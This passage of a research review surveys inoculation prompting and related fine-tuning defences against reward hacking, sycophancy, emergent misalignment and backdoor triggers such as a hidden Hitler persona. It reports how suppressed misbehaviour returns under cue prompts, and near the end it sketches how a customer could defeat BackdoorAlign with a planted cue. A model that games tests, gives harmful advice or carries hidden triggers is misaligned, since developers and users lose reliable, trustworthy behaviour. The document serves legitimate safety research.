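Inoculation did better than PTST on every dataset. All the requests beat PTST on the restaurant reviews and on the coding data, even when half the coding answers used in training were correct. On the maths data, the best of seven warnings that the user might be wrong only slightly reduced the model's agreement with wrong answers. Four of the five requests for abuse led to less harassment than PTST did.

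Wichers and colleagues tested PTST under difficult conditions. Lyu and colleagues designed it to preserve a chat model's existing refusals during fine-tuning on harmless data, but in most of these tests every training example taught the fault directly. Two of the four main models were also base models, which had little training in following instructions like those in a test-time prompt.

The comparison therefore does not show that inoculation would preserve refusals better than PTST. If a school fine-tunes its maths tutor on correct solutions, the solutions contain no unwanted behaviour for the school to request in the training prompt. When Wichers and colleagues tested some of the inoculated models on harmful requests, compliance fell slightly in two models, rose in one and did not change significantly in another.

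A developer could also request the fault in training and add an instruction against it at test time. On the restaurant reviews, adding the instruction "All reviews have a sentiment of 0-4 inclusive, regardless of category" slightly improved accuracy for most of the training requests.

### Choosing the request

Wichers and colleagues propose trying each candidate request on the model before fine-tuning and using the one that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour. This takes much less compute than a training run for every candidate.

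They derive the rule from a simple model. Let $T_r$ be the amount of a trait that the original model shows with request $r$, and $T^*$ the amount in the training answers. If fine-tuning teaches the model to match those answers when the request is present, the trait changes by $T^* - T_r$ under the request. If a fraction $k$ of that change carries over to prompts without the request, then

$$\text{change without the request} = k\,(T^* - T_r).$$

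Suppose the training answers score 100 for flattery, the original model scores 0 and $k$ is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning raises flattery by 100. If a request for flattery already brings the original model to 80, fine-tuning with that request raises flattery by only 20 when the request is left out afterwards.

The same formula predicts that a badly chosen request will block wanted traits. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief. Requesting brevity during training almost eliminated it from the model's later answers, which kept nearly all the playfulness. They then used empathetic and playful answers, with playfulness as the unwanted trait. Requesting playfulness during training stopped the model from learning either trait, because playful answers tend to be empathetic.

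Across 32 combinations of traits, requests and training data, $k$ was close to 1, but somewhat lower for large changes. This supports the formula, although the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the training answers, was trained on them and scored the results.

On the four main datasets, the correlation between how strongly a request brought out the unwanted behaviour before training and how well it worked afterwards was 0.90 for restaurant reviews, 0.69 for abuse, and 0.57 for both the maths data and Mixtral's code. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation. The calculations also included neutral and unrelated instructions, which produced little of the unwanted behaviour and worked badly, so the correlations may overstate how well the rule chooses between relevant requests. On the maths data, requests that produced similar amounts of agreement before training had very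 different effects afterwards.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change its effect. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers far more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". In Tan and colleagues' experiments, two prompts containing the word "malicious" almost eliminated emergent misalignment, while "You are evil" had much less effect.

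The rule doesn't help when none of the requests produces the behaviour, as happened with Qwen 2 base and cheating code. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a similar problem with bad advice and emergent misalignment, possibly because the original models refused harmful requests. Its researchers generated ten rewordings of one prompt and chose "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor", which produced more misalignment.

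### How far less surprise explains the effect

Both groups believe that the request makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to adopt it in general. Several experiments support this. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt about a coding assistant whose work often has subtle errors prevented emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, while a near copy that didn't mention errors failed to prevent it. Grant and colleagues confirmed that inoculation prompts lower the model's prediction loss on answers that show the unwanted trait.

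In a more direct test, Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to speak German under the prompt "You are Alice" and Spanish under "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German answers. When this second stage used a general assistant prompt, the model began to speak German as Bob too, but when it used "You are Alice", the model continued to speak Spanish as Bob. The Alice prompt did not protect the model's Spanish when the researchers skipped the first stage, so it worked only once the model had learned to associate it with German. A similar experiment with capital letters showed a weaker effect.

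Other results are harder to explain this way. None of the requests made Qwen 2 base write cheating code before fine-tuning, yet including them in training still reduced cheating afterwards. The requests may have made such code more likely, but not enough for it to appear in the samples. The model may also have learned to follow the request early in training, which would have reduced the pressure to learn to cheat without being asked.

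Grant and colleagues looked for that pressure inside the model by measuring how closely each training signal pointed towards "evil" in the model's internal states, on a scale where 0 means no push either way. The average fell from 0.0145 with neutral prompts to 0.0023 with inoculation, as the theory predicts. But when they removed this part of the signal during training, inoculation worked as well as before, so it must also protect the model in some other way.

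Preventative steering adds a vector for the unwanted trait to the model's internal states during training. It can prevent the trait while raising the prediction loss, so a defence of this general kind does not always need to make the data less surprising to the model.

A rival explanation is that the model learns to show the trait only when the training prompt is present, whatever that prompt is. In *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* (2026), Maxime Riché (who also worked on the paper by Tan and colleagues) and a co-author writing as nielsrolf argue that this effect complicates the evidence for inoculation. They caution that their experiments used weaker models, traits that were often correlated, and one training run for each result.

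Grant and colleagues found that this cannot be the whole explanation. The model kept 97% of the "evil" it acquired without a defence when random sentences replaced the request in training, and 95% when neutral instructions did. With requests for flattery it kept 66% on average, though this varied widely with the wording. However, changing the system prompt between training and testing removed most of the "evil" that remained after inoculation, and also reduced the trait after several of the unrelated treatments. Lyu and colleagues had seen something similar with PTST, where fine-tuning usually did more damage when the model was tested with the training prompt than with other prompts.

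The two founding papers also conflict on mixed data. Tan and colleagues found that a general request for malice failed when half the examples were good and a trigger marked the bad ones. Wichers and colleagues found that a request for cheating worked when it preceded every example in an equal mix of correct and cheating code. In the discussion below the joint announcement, members of the two projects called for further experiments. One member of the Wichers project had come to think that the request works mainly by making the model behave worse than the training examples, so that training does not strengthen a "reward hacking persona".

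### Costs

Inoculation can make a model more likely to misbehave on request. After fine-tuning on cheating code, an inoculated Qwen 2.5 7B base model cheated more when told to than one trained without inoculation. It also complied more with harmful requests from StrongREJECT. These results come from single training runs, and Qwen 2 base and Mixtral became slightly less compliant. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding refusals to the training data to counter the effect. Tan and colleagues also saw a slight increase in compliance on StrongREJECT, but it was not statistically significant. They suggest inoculating before safety training.

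Grant and colleagues measured how much of a wanted trait was lost. They wrote their "evil" training answers in capital letters and treated the capitals as something the model should learn. Without a defence, 99.4% of the text in later answers was in capitals. This fell to 54.8% when they drew the request for each example at random from a set of three. A single fixed request prevented the "evil" almost completely but also blocked the capitals. They computed the training loss on the prompt as well as the answer, which made this side effect stronger than it is with training on the answers alone.

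The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* gives a reason for such losses. If every example of a wanted trait has the request in front of it, nothing in the data indicates that the trait should appear without the request.

Adding requests for bad behaviour to clean data can also do harm. According to the discussion of the joint announcement, Wichers and colleagues found that it worsened general instruction following on the Reddit task but not on the coding task. Inoculation also seemed less effective after more training steps in early tests on cheating code and abusive replies, perhaps because the model's response to the request gradually changed.

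Inoculation does little to reduce a trait the model already has. When Grant and colleagues continued training a strongly "evil" model on similar data, inoculation lowered its score by only 0.7 points compared with ordinary training. The method also doesn't erase the behaviour it keeps out of ordinary answers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that some later prompts still bring the behaviour back.

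### Reinforcement learning and use by developers

Both founding papers used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates fixed answers. Reward hacking is a particular concern in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and training strengthens those that score well. Inoculation is harder to apply there, because asking for cheating can make the model cheat more during training. A member of the Wichers project reported that general instructions worked less well than specific ones, perhaps because the models could not work out what the general ones implied. A request as general as "obtain reward by any means" may therefore not remove the need to predict each hack.

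In 2025, Azarbal and colleagues, some of whom also worked with Wichers, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. They used different prompts for generating answers and for training on them. Tan and colleagues cite this as evidence that the method can reduce specification gaming.

Two employees of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, helped write the paper by Wichers and colleagues, whose lead authors belonged to Anthropic's fellowship programme. Grant and colleagues credit inoculation and preventative steering with "practical success" and cite a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Their remark does not quantify how much inoculation helped or establish that any developer uses the method routinely.

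Developers who adopt inoculation prompting may want to combine it with other training methods. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested it on two 6.9-billion-parameter models pretrained on data selected to encourage aligned behaviour. The two methods did not measurably interfere with each other, though the models were far smaller than leading commercial models.

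## When the unwanted behaviour returns, and attempts to prevent it

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that behaviour suppressed by inoculation prompting can return when a prompt resembles the training data or the inoculation prompt, an effect they call conditional misalignment. The returning misalignment is as broad as ordinary emergent misalignment. A model trained on insecure code may give harmful advice or endorse extreme views when the prompt contains a cue from that data, even if the question has nothing to do with code.

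### Cues from the training data

Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, fine-tuning on harmless conversations afterwards, and inoculation prompting. They asked each model eight open-ended questions used in earlier studies, first without a cue from the training data and then with one. In most of the coding experiments, the cue was an instruction in the system prompt to format the answer as a Python string.

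The table gives the share of misaligned answers for the first two remedies. In the last two rows, the training data contained insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. The cue in those rows was a note mentioning a class, placed around each question.

| Training data | Model | No cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
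| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | About 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| Insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.3% |

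Mixing harmless conversations into the training data hid the misalignment more than it reduced it. With four harmless examples for every bad one, GPT-4o looked normal on the plain questions but gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time when the questions included the cue. The harmless examples were chats and the bad ones were code, so the model could fit both by behaving badly only when the prompt looked like a coding task.

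The topic of a prompt can also act as a cue. Dubiński and colleagues wrote recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix with 20% fish recipes, and it gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions. One of those questions came from a user bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed this to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

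Fine-tuning on harmless conversations afterwards worked much better than mixing. With the cue, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, or about one in 250, and most of these came from two of the eight questions. The original model gave no misaligned answers with the same cue, so some effect of the insecure code remained.

### Innocent prompts that affect an inoculated model

To test inoculation, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", as Tan and colleagues had done. They repeated the training eight times with different random seeds. Without a system prompt, the models looked aligned. But prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back misaligned answers, and a prompt that encouraged the model to offend politically correct people had an especially strong effect. Misalignment reached 31% under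 the most effective prompt.

Tan and colleagues had already found that telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code could bring the misalignment back. The newer result is more worrying for developers, because an honest customer might well ask for truthfulness in a system prompt.

The same innocent prompts did not cause misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code, so they are not harmful in themselves. The comparison shows that inoculation left some misalignment behind. It did not include a model trained on insecure code without inoculation, so it does not show whether these prompts would have had a stronger effect on an unprotected model.

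### The Hitler persona

An experiment with a hidden persona did include unprotected models. It used a dataset by Betley and colleagues in which 90 questions had answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. None of the answers was harmful on its own. Each question asked for the answer in an unusual format, with a marker before and after it. The dataset also contained 3,000 examples of ordinary instructions and maths problems.

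After fine-tuning on this data, GPT-4.1 may claim to be Hitler and give misaligned answers when a question asks for the unusual format. The researchers saw no unusual behaviour without the format, so it is a backdoor trigger. They included it in all the tests described below.

Dubiński and colleagues tried to prevent this by training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They trained ten models and asked each for its name 1,000 times. Inoculation failed in one of the ten, which they left out of the later results. The table shows how often the models called themselves Hitler:

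| System prompt at test | Trained without inoculation | Trained with inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | At most 1% in seven of ten models |
| The inoculation prompt | 0% | Near 100% |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | From 0% to 90%, depending on the model |

When the models had no system prompt, inoculation almost eliminated the persona, but restoring the inoculation prompt made the persona far more common than it had been without any defence. The same prompt reduced the rate to zero in models trained without it, so the increase came from inoculation, which had turned the prompt into a trigger.

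The prompt about being funny provides weaker evidence because it also brought out the persona in models trained without inoculation, so its effect may not be due to inoculation. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought out the persona at substantial rates in the inoculated models, although it forbids what the training prompt had asked for. These models seem to have responded more to this prompt's topic or wording than to its instruction.

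The near-100% figure measures how often the model adopted a name, not how often it gave harmful advice. Misaligned answers to the eight general questions followed the same pattern, but much more weakly. Without a system prompt, inoculation reduced them from 11% to 6%, and restoring the inoculation prompt raised them to 13%.

Results were quite different with another inoculation prompt, which told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the 20th century might have done. Without a system prompt, none of the models trained with it claimed to be Hitler, and only 2% of their answers were misaligned. The persona did not appear even when the researchers put the prompt back without "well-known" or "20th-century". It appeared in 90% of answers with the full prompt, and often with close paraphrases.

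A more specific description of the persona may therefore have produced a narrower trigger. However, some prompts that did not bring back the name still raised the share of misaligned answers, to as much as 13%, which a developer who tested only for the name would have missed. With only two prompts to compare, Dubiński and colleagues present the results as a range of possible outcomes rather than a rule for choosing a prompt.

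### Training on the model's own answers or on reasoning

Most of these experiments fine-tuned a model on answers it had not written, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own answers. According to Dubiński and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, and that the company had begun using it to train Claude. The researchers did not restore the training prompt in those tests, so they could not tell whether it had become a trigger.

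Dubiński and colleagues approximated this setting with supervised fine-tuning. They told GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods and behave normally otherwise, and kept 6,000 questions to which both models gave confident, wrong answers. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on either its own answers or Qwen3-32B's, using the same instruction as the inoculation prompt.

A model learns little from training on exactly what it would have written anyway. The researchers therefore discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a", so that even GPT-4.1's own answers differed slightly from its usual output.

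With the inoculation prompt restored, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned after it had trained on its own falsehoods, compared with 21.6% after it had trained on Qwen's. The original model gave almost no misaligned answers under this prompt. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers also prevented misalignment under a similar prompt and under one with the opposite meaning. When the experiment was repeated on other models, the method had a large benefit for DeepSeek-V3.1 but not for Qwen3-32B, so it is not reliable across models.

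Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment under the restored prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on ordinary answers from Qwen, but only 3.1% of the time when the data included Qwen's reasoning before each answer. This reasoning may include an explanation that the user wants a wrong answer, which gives the model a harmless reason for the falsehood.

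Less than half of that drop came from the reasoning text. When the researchers removed the reasoning but kept the answers that followed it, the rate still fell to 6.3%, so the reasoning text accounts only for the further fall to 3.1%. The rest of the drop may have come from differences between those answers and the ordinary ones, from the empty reasoning section in each example, or from both.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that inoculation also works better for faults that a model does not already associate with malice. They cite rates of nearly 100% for the Hitler persona, up to 31% for insecure code and 11.6% for the falsehoods. But the first figure measures how often the model claimed the persona's name, while the others measure misaligned answers. The persona model's rate of misaligned answers was 13%, well below that of the model trained on insecure code, so the ordering does not support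 the idea.

### Predicting which prompts will bring it back

A developer cannot test every possible prompt, so it would help to know which ones are likely to bring the unwanted behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that similarity to the training prompt in the model's hidden states is a better guide than similarity in wording, which the examples above show is limited.

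The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five kinds of bad advice, each with a system prompt asking the model to be malicious and evil. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time when that request was restored. The researchers also tried many other prompts, from direct requests for bad advice to descriptions of a harmless assistant.

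For each prompt $t$, they recorded the model's internal state $h(q,t)$ after it had read a question $q$ but before it began to answer. They compared this with $\mu$, the average state over all the inoculated training examples. The score for a prompt is the average similarity over a set of questions $Q$:

$$\text{score}(t)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\cos\bigl(h(q,t),\,\mu\bigr).$$

The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. As a comparison, the researchers used a separate model to measure how similar each prompt's text was to the inoculation prompt. They repeated the whole experiment with capital letters as the unwanted behaviour. The table shows how well each measure ranked the prompts by how strongly they brought the behaviour back, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship:

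| Behaviour | Model | Similar internal states | Similar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad misalignment | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Broad misalignment | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity failed completely for capital letters, probably because a prompt that forbids capitals looks much like one that demands them. Prompts for an announcement or a formal speech, however, might suggest capitals without mentioning them.

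The comparison favoured the internal measure because the researchers used the model layer whose states gave the highest correlation. They also predicted how often each prompt produced the behaviour, not how much more often it did so than in the original model. Some prompts openly asked for harmful advice, which can produce misaligned answers even without fine-tuning, so part of the correlation for misalignment may reflect requests that would affect any model.

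The study also does not show that similar states cause the behaviour to return. Still, a developer who has the weights and knows the training prompt could use the score to choose which prompts to test first. An outside auditor missing either the weights or the training prompt could not calculate the score.

### Suppression or a change of prompt

The standard test compares an inoculated model with one trained and tested under the same neutral prompt. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* objects that changing the prompt between training and testing can itself reduce the unwanted behaviour.

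Write $M(a,b)$ for the share of misaligned answers from a model trained with prompt $a$ and tested with prompt $b$. Let $n$ be the neutral test prompt, $i$ the inoculation prompt and $r$ an irrelevant prompt, such as a fact about honey. The apparent benefit of inoculation then has two parts:

$$M(n,n)-M(i,n)=\bigl[M(n,n)-M(r,n)\bigr]+\bigl[M(r,n)-M(i,n)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing to any other prompt, and the second is the additional effect of the request's content. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misalignment is 40% with the neutral prompt in both phases, 25% after training with the fact about honey, and 5% after inoculation. The apparent benefit of inoculation is 35 percentage points, but 15 of them come from the change of prompt alone.

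Maxime Riché and his co-author looked for this effect in seven experiments based on the two founding papers. They trained some models with irrelevant prompts and others with thousands of rewordings of the request, which makes it harder for the model to tie what it learns to one fixed sentence. The table gives their own ratings of how strongly each experiment showed three signs of the problem:

| Training data | Irrelevant prompts reduce some traits | The request also reduces the wanted trait | Rewording restores some of the wanted trait |
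|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with two chosen traits | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish in capital letters | No | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Reward hacking | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Abusive replies on Reddit | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |
| Code that games its tests | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

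Irrelevant prompts sometimes worked as well as inoculation, but nobody could predict which traits they would affect. With the Spanish data, irrelevant prompts made both habits more likely to appear in other contexts. Even replacing one neutral prompt with another reduced emergent misalignment after training on insecure code.

Rewording the request usually brought back the unwanted trait along with the wanted one. For insecure code, it eliminated the benefit of inoculation. This is consistent with the objection but doesn't prove it, because varied wording might also make real inoculation slower to take effect. Riché and his co-author acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

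They also describe another way to misread the results. If the prompt asks for everything the data teaches, the model may already give such answers and have almost nothing left to learn. A prompt that asks for harmful medical advice could then appear to prevent emergent misalignment only because it prevents learning. A developer who wanted the model to learn something else from the same data would gain nothing.

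To control for the change of prompt, they recommend three different system prompts: one for training the unprotected model, one for inoculation and one for testing both. The prompt then changes between training and testing for every model. Researchers should also include irrelevant training prompts as a comparison and vary the wording of any fixed prompt.

Inoculation can still be real despite this objection, and Riché and his co-author say that the method mainly involves genuine inoculation when it works well. In the experiments by Grant and colleagues described earlier, training with random sentences gave almost no protection. The size of the effect depends on the model and the data.

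To show that the behaviour has gone, researchers have to test the model under the training prompt and similar prompts, and compare its results with the original model's results under the same prompts. A test under a neutral prompt cannot show this, even if it is well controlled.

### Teaching the same answers with and without the old prompt

If the inoculation prompt has become a trigger, the developer can train the model to ignore it. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, did this with consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer to two versions of a prompt. They applied it after inoculation:

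1. Ask the inoculated model about 200 questions without the inoculation prompt, and save its answers.
2. Put the inoculation prompt back before each question, and pair it with the saved answer.
3. Fine-tune the inoculated model on these pairs for one epoch.

If $a_i$ is the saved answer to question $u_i$ and $s_{\text{inoc}}$ is the inoculation prompt, the training minimises

$$-\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid s_{\text{inoc}}, u_i;\theta).$$

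The model learns to give its ordinary answers even when the prompt asks for bad ones. In one version, the researchers also removed pairs with misaligned answers, which left about 126 pairs, and both versions worked.

Gautam and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B after training them on harmful advice about extreme sports, finance or medicine. When trained on the sports data with an inoculation prompt, the three models gave almost no misaligned answers without a system prompt, but 28.9% to 40.4% of their answers were misaligned when the inoculation prompt was restored. Consistency training reduced these rates by 96% to 100%. After this training, the average misalignment rate with the inoculation prompt was at most 2% on all three kinds of advice.

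More training alone does not explain the improvement. Fine-tuning the inoculated models on 200 general instructions from Alpaca reduced misalignment only partly. In a shorter account of the work, Gautam and Shah describe another comparison, in which training on the harmful advice continued with a neutral prompt, such as one about sports, and most of the gap between the two prompts remained.

The repair also worked on prompts that the model had not seen in training. The researchers tested 17, including paraphrases of the inoculation prompt and descriptions of a character, such as a sports professional who skips the disclaimers. On the sports data, misalignment was at most 3% under every paraphrase and character. It was at most 4% on the medical data and 2% on the financial data under every prompt except the strongest general one, which resembled "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and still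 produced a notable amount of misalignment.

Some of the remaining unwanted behaviour may have little to do with inoculation, because a direct request to be evil can also affect a model that has had no harmful training. The main test used only five answers to each of eight questions, so the true rate could be a few percent even when the measured rate was zero. The researchers also did not report whether the repair survives later fine-tuning.

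Consistency training reinforces whatever the model does without the old prompt. If inoculation has already failed under ordinary prompts, this training would spread the bad answers further. Gautam and colleagues cite earlier work in which it reinforced misalignment that a model already had. The developer therefore has to check the saved answers before training on them.

### Leaving some examples without the request

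Ordinary inoculation puts the same request before every training example. Stratified inoculation, which researchers funded by the Center on Long-Term Risk developed, puts it only before examples that may show the unwanted trait. This method needs a small set of examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one.

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer in French, but 95% of the training answers are in capitalised French and 5% are in ordinary French. The capitalised answers follow a request for capitals. The ordinary answers follow various other prompts, such as neutral instructions, unrelated statements and instructions not to use capitals. The developer repeats the ordinary examples until they make up a quarter of the training, so that the model often sees French without capitals when nobody asks for them.

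The researchers tested stratified inoculation on six pairs of traits, with models from 7 to 70 billion parameters and three training runs for each condition. In all six, when prompts did not ask for the unwanted trait, models trained this way showed it less often than models trained with ordinary inoculation. On average, they also kept more of the wanted trait. In the three experiments with harmful advice, they showed less emergent misalignment too.

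The extra clean examples explain only part of the improvement. When the researchers repeated them just as often but put the inoculation request before them, the results improved less, so the choice of prompts also matters. The unwanted trait returned more often on average when the clean examples all used one neutral prompt than when they used varied prompts.

A small set of clean examples can be enough if it is repeated. Repeating a 5% set until it filled a quarter of the training data worked about as well as using 25% or 50% distinct clean examples. However, if a faulty example enters the clean set, the model learns to show the fault under ordinary prompts. Leaving a clean example among those trained with the request does little harm, so it is safer to leave doubtful examples out of the clean set.

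The unwanted trait still appears when someone asks for it directly. The researchers tried to weaken this by replacing some of the faulty answers under the request with clean ones. If $x$ is the percentage replaced, the strength of the trait under the request was roughly

$$1-\frac{x}{100}$$

of its original level. They replaced up to half of the answers, which left about half of the effect.

They also tried to tie the trait to a password. The faulty examples included the request and a clause saying that it applied only when a certain password was present. The clean examples had either the request without that clause, the request with a wrong password, or an ordinary prompt. The model therefore had to learn not to show the trait in response to the request alone.

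In all six experiments, the correct password produced far more of the unwanted trait than any of nine wrong passwords or three altered forms of the correct one. Leaving out the password, or using it without the request, also greatly reduced the trait. A provider could delete the password from users' messages before the model reads them.

This makes the defence depend on keeping a secret, as with the magic tokens that select an unfiltered mode. The researchers did not search systematically for other prompts that might have the same effect. Someone with the weights could run that search or fine-tune the model again. Every experiment also had one wanted and one unwanted trait, with clean and faulty versions of the same answers. Real data is less tidy, and a developer would need a reliable way to find the clean examples.

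### A token with a meaning learned in advance

Ordinary prompts don't contain made-up tokens, so a made-up token might be a safer trigger than an English sentence. But a new token means nothing to the model, so it gives the model no explanation for the bad answers in training. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, first taught the model what the token meant.

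The researchers started with a 120-billion-parameter model from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family that had not yet been trained as an assistant. They first trained it on about 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave for research purposes in a "quarantine" mode and behave well everywhere else. A new token represented this mode. They then taught the model to hold conversations and trained it on 18,447 examples of risky advice, with the token in the system prompt.

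The risky answers also had a harmless style, such as German or Shakespearean English, so that the researchers could check what else the model learned. They tested it without the token, both on requests for advice and on a broader set of misalignment tests. The figures below are average rates of misalignment from 0 to 1:

| Model and system prompt at test | Risky advice | Broader tests |
|---|---|---|
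| No special documents, ordinary prompt | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Learned token, ordinary prompt | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Learned token, prompt mentions "sandbox mode" | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Learned token, prompt mentions "simulation mode" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Learned token, prompt mentions "quarantine mode" | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The method more than halved misalignment under the ordinary prompt, and the model still used the harmless styles elsewhere. But the ordinary word "quarantine" removed all the benefit on risky advice, even without the special token. The word had no effect before the model trained on risky advice. Ordinary words can therefore still act as triggers when the method uses a unique token, because the documents that gave the token its meaning also connected it to related ideas.

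Some of the benefit did not depend on the documents' safety content. Documents in which the special mode made an AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or had no effect, lowered misalignment by an average of 9 points on risky advice and 13 on the broader tests. The documents about unsafe behaviour lowered it by about 32 and 20 points, respectively. The system prompts alone do not explain these reductions, because they had no such benefit in a model that had not been trained on any special documents.

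Ordinary inoculation took much less work than the learned token, and it led to less risky advice and about the same amount of broader misalignment. It worked for O'Brien and colleagues with 64 rewordings of the request, so varied wording does not always ruin the method, although the experiments by Riché and his co-author might suggest that it does.

The learned token did better than ordinary inoculation in one reinforcement-learning experiment, which rewarded the model only for harmful advice. With documents that covered several kinds of unsafe behaviour, the token kept misalignment near its minimum in every run, whereas ordinary inoculation failed in at least one. When the reward also depended on following formatting instructions, ordinary inoculation worked better. Adding similar formatting instructions to the test questions then brought back some misalignment in the models with the learned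 token, because the format had become a cue.

The method also depends heavily on its settings. It did not work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family, and on a 550-billion-parameter model it reduced broad misalignment but not risky advice. Using more documents did not reliably help. In a separate series of runs on the 120-billion-parameter model, the rate of risky advice was 0.26 with 300 million tokens of documents and 0.38 with 1.8 billion.

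### What this implies for PTST and BackdoorAlign

None of these experiments tested Pure Tuning, Safe Testing (PTST) or BackdoorAlign. Both defences also rely on a difference between the training and test prompts, so similar failures are plausible, but most of what follows is inference.

If some of the loss of safety depends on the training context, a harmful request that resembles the training data could weaken PTST's protection even with the safety prompt in place. The results from Lyu and colleagues fit this idea, because Llama 2 answered a larger share of the harmful requests that began like its training maths problems than of the direct ones. But the two sets asked for different things, so the format may not be the only cause. A better test would be to write the same harmful requests in both styles, similar to how Dubiński and colleagues changed a road trip to a fishing trip.

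With both PTST and inoculation, training also affects how the model behaves under prompts that resemble the training prompt. An owner who uses PTST should therefore keep both the safety prompt and any similar prompts out of training.

A hostile customer could try to defeat BackdoorAlign by putting an unusual phrase or format in every harmful example and using it again at inference. This cue would favour compliance and so compete with the provider's secret prefix, which would favour refusal. Wang and colleagues did not test a cue that appeared only in the customer's data.

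A provider might reduce this risk by writing its safety examples in the customer's own format, including the same system prompt and any repeated phrases. The results on stratified inoculation suggest that varying the contexts would help too. This remedy is also untested for BackdoorAlign, and it could fail if the customer's cue is hard to notice.

If strings similar to the secret prefix also work as triggers, the consequences are milder than with inoculation, because those strings would make the model refuse. This might help if a software error cut off part of the prefix. It could also cause needless refusals, though an ordinary message is unlikely to resemble a long string of random tokens.

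Consistency training could in principle make both defences less dependent on their added text. The owner would collect the model's refusals with the safety prompt or secret prefix in place, then train it to give the same refusals without that text. Meta's context distillation for Llama 2-Chat worked similarly. However, when Gautam and colleagues used this form of consistency training against jailbreaks, the average attack success rate across five models on one set of harmful requests was 35% before training and 36% after.
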